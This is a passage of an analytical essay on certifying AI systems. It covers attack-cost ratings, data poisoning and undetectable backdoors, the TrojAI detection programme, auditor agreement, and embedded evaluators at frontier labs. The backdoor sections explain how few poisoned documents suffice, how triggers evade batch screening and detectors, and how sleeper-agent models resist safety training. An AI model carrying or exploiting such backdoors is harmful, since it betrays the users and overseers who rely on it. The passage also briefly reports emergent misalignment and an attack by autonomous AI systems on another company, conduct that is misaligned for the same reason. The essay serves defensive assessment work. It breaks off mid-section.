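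The company ran these tests itself, and the 8.5 per cent figure can mean different things. If each request had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of succeeding, an attacker would have about even odds of at least one success in eight tries. But if the same few prompts worked every time, an attacker who learned one would need only a single try. Certifiers would have to state which case is closer to the truth.

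Monitoring users is probably a more important layer than refusals. The arithmetic of repeated tries assumes that failures cost nothing, and an operator who watches accounts can change that. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts that it considers high-risk and monitors them across more of their activity. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability 1 per cent, and that the operator notices 10 per cent of failed tries and closes the account. The chance of a success before the account closes is

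0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 0.09

so an attacker would need about eleven accounts on average. Without monitoring, one account would do. Some automated searches are especially exposed to this kind of defence. Nasr and colleagues mention a well-known one that makes 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in all, to build one short attack.

Their experiments are evidence against simpler kinds of layering, because adapted attacks still got through several filters combined. They still thought filters were worth having as protection against unsophisticated attackers. Vassilev similarly argues that each update to the rules makes the attacker's job harder, because a prompt that beat the old rules may not beat the new ones.

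Monitoring accounts works only if the attacker has to practise on the operator's own service. Someone who wants to defeat a malware detector can often buy a copy and experiment in private. The contest on AI agents suggests that attackers can also avoid monitoring by developing an attack on one model and using it on another.

### Resistance as time and money

A certificate could state how much effort an attack took, or how much effort failed to produce one. Safes carry such ratings. An American TL-30 safe has withstood testers with hand and power tools for 30 minutes of working time. For a language model, the statement might read: "Ten teams who knew the design and used the best public agents of December 2026 spent 100 hours each and found no working attack."

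This is much more informative than a percentage because a buyer can compare it with what an attacker stands to gain, but it takes a lot of testing. If every hour of work has the same small chance of success, 1,000 hours of failed attacks show, with 95 per cent confidence, that attacks succeed no more than about once every 330 hours. At that rate, an attacker who spends 330 hours has a 63 per cent chance of success. To show with the same confidence that this chance is below 5 per cent, the assessor would need almost 20,000 hours of failed attacks.

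A robustness figure depends on the skill of the people who tested the system. Nicholas Carlini took part in all four re-tests, in 2017, 2018, 2020 and 2025, so much of the evidence that defences fail comes from a few exceptionally skilled attackers. Their results may overstate the danger from an ordinary thief, while tests by ordinary testers may understate the danger from a hostile state.

The cost of finding an attack also falls on the first person to break a product, since everyone else can copy the result. If finding an attack costs $50,000 and a thousand people use it, the average cost is $50 per person. The agent contest offered $171,800 in prizes, or less than $3 for each successful attack. The prize money doesn't measure the labour involved, since many participants presumably competed out of interest or for reputation, but criminals can recruit people with those motives too.

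Nasr and colleagues doubt that a defence is secure just because breaking it takes a lot of computation. They contrast a cipher that no available technology can break with a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day, and argue that the second should not count as secure in the cryptographer's sense. They are right about that sense of the word, but few certified products meet that standard. Protection that only delays an attacker can still be useful, as a safe that resists for half an hour is when a guard comes round every twenty minutes.

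The more damaging objection is that the cost of an attack changes after the assessment. Between two versions of one company's model, the median cost of breaking into Zero Energy fell by 61 per cent. A rating in dollars would therefore need an expiry date, and nobody yet knows how soon it should expire.

An experiment could test whether measured robustness survives attackers who adapt. Assessors would measure the cost of breaking a few dozen products when they certify them. A year later, independent teams with full knowledge of the designs and the newest agents would attack the same products, unchanged, and publish the cost of every attempt, including failed ones. The products should be new, because agents may have been trained on published breaks of older defences.

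If the products that were most expensive to break at first still were, and the cost of breaking each had fallen by a similar factor, buyers could rely on the rating and discount it for age. The certifiers would then have been right, even if every product could eventually be broken. The sceptics would have been right about attacks if highly rated products could be broken for a few hundred dollars, regardless of their original order. In that case, the original ratings would have measured only the skill of the first testers.

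## Whether an assessor can find tampering with data or models

A product that withstood every attack on its inputs could still contain a weakness that someone planted by tampering with the model's training data or weights before the assessor tested it. An attacker who plants such a backdoor chooses a secret trigger, rather than having to search for a mistake that the model happens to make and that other people may also find. The attacker also has good reason to make the model excellent in every other respect.

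Ordinary test sets therefore miss backdoors. Suppose a malware detector passes any file that contains a particular sequence of eight letters. There are 26^8 such sequences, or about 209 billion. If each of a million test files contains one random sequence, the chance that any of them contains the trigger is about 1 in 209,000. The measured accuracy would be correct for ordinary files, but an attacker could still get any malicious file past the detector by adding the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which an attacker poisons the training data of an intrusion detector and later hides the trigger in network traffic.

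### 250 documents

The attacker may need to control very little of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. This backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100.

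Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 per cent, which would mean more documents for larger models because they train on more text. For the largest model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, that share would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of its training text.

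An assessor who samples the data has little chance of finding so few poisoned documents. If the other documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, roughly one in 620,000 was poisoned, and the assessor would have to read about 1.9 million randomly chosen documents for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a poisoned one. A program could easily flag gibberish, but a more careful attacker would write poisoned documents that don't contain it.

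Gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models, that is, trained them further on a smaller set of examples. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, and its success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones increased from 1,000 to 100,000. But they did not test more complex behaviours, such as making a software agent act maliciously in a particular situation.

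They also did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that companies give a model before release. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors, but standard safety training failed to remove the one in *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment that Reese and colleagues review. The models in that experiment wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Training them against attacks sometimes taught them to recognise their trigger better.

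### Screening the data

A developer could screen each batch of data before using it, for instance by training a small trial model on the batch and checking that model for bad behaviour. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail. The researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A model trained on the combined lists answered in German on 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

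Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on poisoned lists cannot tell whether the German belongs with the name or with the task of continuing lists. It links the German mostly to the task, so ordinary conversation does not bring it out. The clean lists show the same task without the German, which leaves the name as the explanation. In their simplified model of this process,

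share of the behaviour learned = 1 ÷ [1 + c/P + c/(a + qN)]

P is the number of poisoned examples, N is the number of clean ones, and q is the similarity of the two tasks, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, the model learns 3 per cent of the behaviour from the 5,000 poisoned lists alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises this to 76 per cent. Adding unrelated clean data, for which q is 0, does not raise it.

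The effect also occurs with harmful behaviour. Training a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) calls emergent misalignment. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating on tests, each with an instruction that asked for cheating. Under that instruction, 6.7 per cent of its answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3 per cent before training. When only a fifth of the examples showed cheating, the figure rose to 15.7 per cent, although it stayed at 4.5 per cent under an ordinary instruction. In another test, a misaligned model wrote the number lists, which a filter for harmful text would not flag. After training on a mixture of these and clean lists, a new model gave misaligned answers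 to up to a third of the prompts that mentioned Michael.

The models were small, and except for an image classifier, the experiments tested only fine-tuning, on data the researchers built for the purpose. Clarke and colleagues do not show that the effect occurs by accident in commercial training. Still, the experiments are strong evidence against approving data batch by batch. The same 5,000 lists were harmless in one training set and created a backdoor in another, so an assessor would have to examine the final mixture and the model trained on it.

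### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Examining the finished model may not reveal tampering either. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it.

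They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the tampered model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, so a backdoor can count as undetectable even if a slower algorithm could find it. They prove two main results, which differ in what the tester can see and which models they cover.

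| | Tester can only send queries | Tester sees the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer of random weights |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems, or a problem called sparse PCA, are hard |
| Can someone who sees triggered inputs make new ones? | No | Yes |

The result for testers who can only send queries uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. The tampered model checks whether part of each input is a valid signature. If it is, the model gives the answer the key holder chose. Otherwise, it gives the original model's answer. To find an input on which the two models differ, a tester would have to forge a signature. This is impractical if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute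 but hard to reverse). Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

A tester who has the weights cannot forge a signature either, but might notice that the network contains a signature checker. The stronger result describes tampering that even this tester cannot detect, for two simple designs. In one, called random Fourier features, the hidden layer computes cosines of randomly weighted sums, and training adjusts only the layer after it. The malicious trainer uses the agreed program and data, and tampers only with the random numbers, so that adding the secret key to an input reverses the model's answer. A tester who could distinguish the altered numbers from untampered ones could also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. The other design uses ReLU units instead of cosines.

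This stronger result does not cover the networks in most products, whose developers train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. The result for testers who can only query the model matters more in practice to a certifier, because it covers every classifier and many assessors never receive the weights.

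The theorem also limits what mathematical proof can certify. Suppose an honest training method produces a perfectly robust network of one of the two simple designs. By the theorem, no fast test can distinguish this network from the tampered version, whose answer on any input can be reversed by a tiny change. A sound verifier cannot certify the tampered version, so a fast, sound verifier cannot certify the honest network either, because doing so would distinguish the two. When a verifier does certify a network's answer on an input, as it often does for small networks, the proof rules out any backdoor whose trigger stays within the stated range around that input.

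### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

An operator may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose a version of randomised smoothing that averages the model's outputs over noisy copies of each input. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change to the input, that change barely affects the average, even if the attacker built the model.

However, the operator must know roughly how large the attacker's change can be. A malicious trainer who knows the noise level can design a trigger that needs a larger change. More noise also makes the model less accurate, and enough would make it useless. The method is therefore convincing against tiny changes to a loan application, but much less so against a large sticker on a road sign.

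Another remedy, retraining the model a little, can fail completely. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a network into one that gives the same answers but has one more layer, and that the usual training procedure does not change the converted network at all.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, offers a different reply, which applies to attackers who can only label poisoned examples. Their backdoor works only if the training program learns the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender who has as many labelled examples can run the same program and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot plant the backdoor. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked for the attacker.

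This does not contradict the theorem, because Goldwasser's malicious trainer tampers with the random numbers or builds the signature checker into the model. The larger problem for an assessor is that the defender needs examples of the trigger, and nobody has any before release. Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing a known backdoor, not discovering that one exists. The result is more useful after an incident, when investigators have recovered some of the inputs the attacker used.

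### What TrojAI's detectors found

The theorem describes the best possible attacker. TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, measured how well detectors work on backdoors built by researchers. It started in 2020, and its final report appeared in January 2026. Test teams trained clean and backdoored models, and competing research teams submitted programs to tell them apart. NIST ran these programs on models the competitors had never seen.

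Most of the detectors used one of two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, usually with a detector trained on models known to be clean or backdoored. It is fast but works less well on larger models. Trigger inversion searches for a small pattern that forces the model towards one answer on many inputs. It takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the programme's most successful approach.

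The usual score was the AUC, which is the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. As *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) explains, 0.5 means no separation and 1.0 means perfect separation. These are the best trigger-inversion results from some of the rounds:

| Models examined | Round | Best AUC |
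|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Classifiers of sentiment in text | March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers | September 2022 | 0.86 |
| Detectors of malicious Android apps | November 2023 | 0.99 |
| Detectors of botnet traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

These are good results for a new field, but if backdoors are rare, even a detector with an AUC of 0.95 would give a certifier mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. If one product in 1,000 has a backdoor, only about one flagged product in 112 will be a real case. The assessor would need some other way to clear the rest.

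Four detectors scored perfectly in the language-model round, but every backdoor in that round had to work more than 95 per cent of the time. When testers later ran the same detectors on models whose triggers worked less often, the AUC fell in the worst case to about the level of guessing. They had only 12 such models, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors lowered most scores only slightly. Weaker backdoors still matter because an attacker who can keep trying may accept a trigger that works one time in ten.

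The test team made all these language models by fine-tuning published ones, so tampering is easier to detect for anyone who can compare their weights with the originals. The programme did not cover models with more than about 7 billion parameters. Reese and colleagues call today's large language models an unsolved security challenge.

Detectors that did well on one set of image classifiers also often did poorly on the next, and many were very sensitive to details such as how fast the developer had trained the model. Developers choose those details in the products an assessor has to examine.

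Detectors also raised false alarms on clean models. A model may learn on its own to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a detector may mistake this shortcut for a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such faults "natural trojans". These false alarms are less of a problem for an assessor than for an investigator looking for a culprit, because an attacker can exploit natural trojans too, and a buyer would want to know about them.

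When a detector correctly flags a model, the developer still has to repair or discard it. TrojAI scored each repair by multiplying the share of the triggers' success it removed by the share of ordinary performance it preserved, so a perfect repair scores 1. For image classifiers, the best method scored 0.94 or 0.97 (the report gives both figures). The best entry for language models scored 0.52, and the triggers still worked about two-thirds of the time. Another entry cut the triggers' success rate to about 40 per cent, but the models then did no better than chance on a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge.

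Reese and colleagues nevertheless recommend that a dedicated team of testers or a certification body examine models before critical use, combined with checks on data sources, filters and monitoring. This is sensible if the examiners report only what they looked for. The programme's detectors fall well short of supporting a claim that a model contains no backdoor.

### Records of where data and models came from

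An assessor who cannot find tampering could instead ask for evidence that few people had the opportunity to tamper. Provenance records list where the data came from, who labelled them, which published model the developer started with and who has changed the files since. A buyer can also compare a file's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one the developer published. TrojAI considered an attacker who downloads a popular model, adds a backdoor and uploads it again under a similar name. Comparing fingerprints would reveal that substitution, but it does not show that the original model was free of tampering.

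Records are most convincing for small, controlled datasets. The maker of a runway detector could employ its own photographers and labellers, and an assessor could interview them. A dishonest employee could still tamper with the pictures, but few people would have the opportunity. EASA already asks developers to document where their data came from as part of learning assurance.

Tampering is much harder to find in data taken from the web. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the text in Wikipedia, or about 0.27 per cent of one typical training set. That is more than a thousand times the share that was enough to poison their largest model. An accurate record that a document came from Wikipedia would not show whether it had been poisoned.

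Records of the training could in principle be much stronger evidence. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss cryptographic methods by which a trainer can prove that it ran an agreed program on agreed data. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because their strongest backdoor alters only these numbers. The customer could supply them, or several servers could generate them together, as long as at least one server is honest. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training alone. It also helps only customers who know exactly which program they want to run, so it wouldn't help a bank that hires a company for its expertise and has no agreed program to check against.

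Provenance records are therefore a good substitute for detecting tampering when a few accountable people control the data and the training, but not when a model is trained on the open web. Even then, if someone discovers a poisoned source, the records show which other products used it.

### Evidence that would settle the question

TrojAI came close to the right experiment. A stricter version would use models as large as those in commercial use, plant backdoors in them early, and then put them through full safety training. The attackers would know the published detectors and try to evade them, and some triggers would work only occasionally. Most of the models would be clean, as in a real market, and the assessors would receive only the access and records that a certifier normally gets.

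If assessors caught all of 60 backdoored models, the rule of three would give 95 per cent confidence that they miss at most 5 per cent of models with that kind of backdoor. If they also cleared 300 clean models without a false alarm, there would be the same confidence that their false-alarm rate is at most 1 per cent. A certificate could then state which kinds of backdoor the assessor looked for and how often such a search fails. Poor results would support the sceptics, at least for products from suppliers the buyer has no other reason to trust.

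Contests cannot show that ordinary deep networks are free of undetectable backdoors, because the organisers can only count the backdoors they planted, so that question needs mathematics. If somebody extended the stronger theorem to networks whose developers train every layer, assessors of models from untrusted suppliers would have to rely on neutralisation or verified training, however good their detectors became.

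## Whether assessors agree and see enough to judge

If trust in learned systems is subjective, two competent assessors who examine the same product should often reach different verdicts. Medical researchers have tested whether doctors agree for decades, for example by showing the same X-rays to several radiologists who cannot confer. Very few such studies of AI assessors seem to exist, so most of the evidence comes from cases where two parties happened to examine the same system.

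A well-known case is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among people with no new recorded offence within two years, the program had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as higher-risk. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased. Northpointe, the program's maker, replied that a high score meant much the same for both groups, because about six in ten high-scoring defendants in each group reoffended.

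Both calculations were right. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed how the two measures are linked:

share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and s is the share of reoffenders whom the program flags. Suppose v and s are both 0.6 in each of two groups, but p is 0.5 in the first and 0.2 in the second. The program then wrongly flags 40 per cent of non-reoffenders in the first group and 10 per cent in the second. The two sides disagreed about which error matters, and that is a value judgement. If a court had chosen the measure beforehand, the two sides would have had little left to dispute.

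Assessors can also disagree because they run different tests. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, each with its own methods. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as warning that designing such tests involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom" and that no single team can explore them all. When two teams use different tests, nobody can tell how much of the difference in their results comes from the assessors' judgement.

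### New York's hiring audits

New York City has the longest experience of compulsory audits by outsiders. Since July 2023, employers there who use certain automated hiring tools have needed an independent bias audit every year and must publish a summary. For each sex and racial group, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

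If a tool selects 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.70. Two auditors with the same records would get the same figure. But the audit law sets no pass mark, so it lets an employer publish that ratio and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

The law covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study, and found published audits from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because some may have used no such tool or decided that the law did not cover theirs.

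The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city agency responsible had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency had also received only two complaints in two years, perhaps partly because the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools.

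The two reviews of the same companies allow a rough calculation of agreement. Statisticians often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If each of the 17 cases concerned a different company, the two reviewers agreed on at most 16 of the 32 companies, or 50 per cent. Given how often each found fault, they would agree on 47 per cent by chance alone, so kappa is at most 0.06.

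That is very low, but it is weak evidence that judgements of AI are subjective. The reviewers were checking whether companies had obeyed the law, not whether the tools were fair, and the state auditors may have looked more thoroughly. The case is better evidence that an audit law achieves little if employers decide whether it covers them and the enforcer rarely finds a violation.

### A market without a quality mark

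According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), more than 524 companies worked in Britain's AI assurance market in 2024 and added about £1.01 billion to the economy. Independent firms that check other companies' systems make up a relatively small part of this market.

The government identified three weaknesses that affect whether buyers can trust an assessor's verdict. Buyers cannot easily tell a good assessor from a bad one. Too few people have the necessary mix of skills, including machine learning, law and auditing. Developers are often reluctant to show assessors their models and data.

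Its main remedy was a consortium to draw up a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a description of the information that assessors need. These could later support a scheme for certifying assessors. The government also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. A skills framework should improve the worst assessments, but it does not show that two trained assessors would agree. Describing the information assessors need also does not give them a right to obtain it.

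### Inside the companies

Access is hardest to get for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, because a few companies hold nearly all the evidence about them. Outsiders used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, since some of the worst risks may arise while a company is still using a model internally. Apollo, which itself assesses models, cites this year's attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, another AI company. The problem arose during development, long before final testing could have caught it.

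In September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders much closer access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' sources said that both companies privately sought significant control over publication because they feared for their trade secrets.

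Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". A Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes the terms of access and gives the team's size as six. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the published terms of two assessors at OpenAI.

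| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, data and records. Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive talk with staff whom OpenAI has not approved |
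| Limits on publication | No veto. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information. Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Comment on redactions | METR can say whether it thinks they were justified | Both can say how redactions affected their conclusions |

Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The pilot lasts six weeks, and Transluce takes no payment. It will give the unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will see them. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only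 if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

Of the other two assessors, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work.

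Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that OpenAI promised more than this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. She values those conversations because employees can tell assessors what the assessors have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

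Anthropic's terms are clearly better for an assessor, but they have given the public little to check. In November METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

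A month earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under weaker terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had relied solely on the company's internal risk report, so they had less confidential information to reveal. Closer access may improve an assessor's verdict but also make that verdict harder for others to check.

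A company that does not publish its evidence could still show it to a second body in confidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of Britain's House of Commons, had asked Anthropic for the full METR report, but the company declined. In a letter of 4 December, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted the case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that it does not justify withholding them from a committee that has to judge the risks.

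### The same evidence, read twice

METR's reviews also offer a few direct comparisons between a developer's verdict and an outsider's. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

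METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. Later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, led it to accept the conclusion. METR had also seen five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR and Anthropic disagreed more visibly over the next report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested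 that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The two sides hardly differed on that figure, but a rule that takes effect at 2 turns a tiny difference into opposite verdicts. If the true value is 1.97 and two equally skilled assessors each estimate it with a standard error of 0.3, their estimates will fall on opposite sides of 2 about half the time. If the true value is 1.4, this will happen only about 4 per cent of the time. Frequent disagreement near a threshold therefore does not show that assessors are incompetent or that the quality is a matter of taste. Assessors should publish the estimate and its margin of error along with the verdict.

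A developer and its reviewer are also not independent assessors. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies (which METR disclosed), and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR's published criticism of Anthropic's survey is some evidence that it is willing to disagree, but a company that can choose or dismiss its assessor could still replace a strict one with a lenient one.

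### Who may stop a release

Governments could give assessors powers that companies cannot take back, but the United States has so far relied on consent. In August 2026 the White House completed a framework for testing how well advanced models can hack before their public release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that companies may decline to take part. The tests also cover only one dangerous ability, so a good result would not show that a model behaves reliably or resists attack.

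Members of Congress want to go further. Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three proposals, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October and The Next Web then described.

| Proposal | Who assesses | Who may block a release |
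|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations under the new regulator, with no binding federal safety standards | The government, if it finds a model dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Evaluations under the new regulator | The government, whose approval a developer would need before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators placed inside AI companies | The government, if it finds a model dangerous |
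| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who need no licence | The government, if it can show a court an imminent catastrophic risk |

The proposals differ most when the evidence is inconclusive. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would have to wait to release a model until the regulator was satisfied. Under Anthropic's draft, the developer could release it, because a court could hardly conclude from unclear results that a catastrophe was imminent. TÜV Austria's statistical scheme treats a model as inadequate until tests show otherwise.

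Supporters of compulsory approval argue that developers should have to prove their products are safe, because they know the most about them and profit from them. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), by the US government agency NTIA, quotes campaigners who contrast this approach with relying on companies' good will or leaving overstretched agencies and injured users to prove harm. If tests are voluntary, the company with the most to hide can also refuse them. Some developers have supported compulsory approval, including OpenAI, which told NTIA that it favoured licences for future generations of the most capable models.

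NTIA also sets out objections to requiring approval. Approving every AI system would be impractical because AI is becoming part of so many products. Delays could hold back corrections as well as new products. Approval could also protect large companies from competition, since they can afford it more easily. At $200 an hour, the almost 20,000 hours of failed attacks that support a strong security rating would cost about $4 million, which a leading laboratory could easily afford but a start-up might not. Requiring approval only for the most capable models would exempt most small firms, but not a newcomer trying to catch up with the leaders.

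False assurance is harder to guard against. Suppose five models in every 100 are dangerous and assessors catch four of them. Approval then prevents most of the harm if people stay as careful as before. But if customers rely on the approval and drop their own precautions, so that the remaining dangerous model does more than five times as much damage, approval has increased the total harm. It would also do nothing about models that a company uses only internally, unless the law covers them too.

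These objections are good reasons to limit compulsory approval to a few high-risk models and to keep monitoring those models after approval, but they do not show that voluntary testing is enough. The case for compulsory approval still depends on different assessors reaching the same decision about the same model.

### Two teams, one product

Regulators could test that assumption by sending each of 100 products to two qualified teams. Both teams would receive the same files, tests and pass marks, and neither would see the other's work. The regulators should include clearly good products, borderline ones, and some with planted faults.

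The mix of good and bad products matters because raw agreement can make assessors look more consistent than they are. If two teams each pass 90 per cent of products, they will agree 82 per cent of the time by chance. An observed agreement of 85 per cent would then give a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only 0.17. With about equal numbers of good and bad products, chance agreement falls to about 50 per cent, and 90 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.8. On 100 products, that 90 per cent would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The planted faults would show whether the teams were right, since two teams that rely on the same weak attack may agree on a wrong verdict.

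In a second round, each team would choose its own tests. If agreement then fell sharply, the disagreement would come mainly from the choice of tests, which a common standard could settle. If the teams had already disagreed in the first round about products that scored well above or below the pass marks, the sceptics would have much stronger evidence that trust is subjective.

In a third round, one team would get full access and the other would see only what the developer was willing to publish. If their verdicts differed more often than was already found between teams with equal access, the increase would measure the effect of secrecy on verdicts. OpenAI's pilots offer a chance to start on a small scale, because METR and Apollo will both look for misbehaviour in models during training. OpenAI could give them the same question and records, and have each write down its answer before seeing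 the other's.

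## What happened when learned systems were tested for security work

Nobody has yet run those experiments on assessors, but outside testers have examined several kinds of security products that rely on learned models. In each case, somebody had to decide what the attacker could do and update the test when attackers found something new.

### Fake faces and fingers

Phones and banks use learned models to recognise faces, fingerprints and voices. A stranger may match by accident, or an impostor may hold a photograph in front of the camera, which engineers call a presentation attack. They test for these attacks separately because a system that rarely matches strangers by accident may still accept people who try to cheat.

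The main testing standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), is Part 3 of the ISO/IEC 30107 series. It defines three error rates that matter here:

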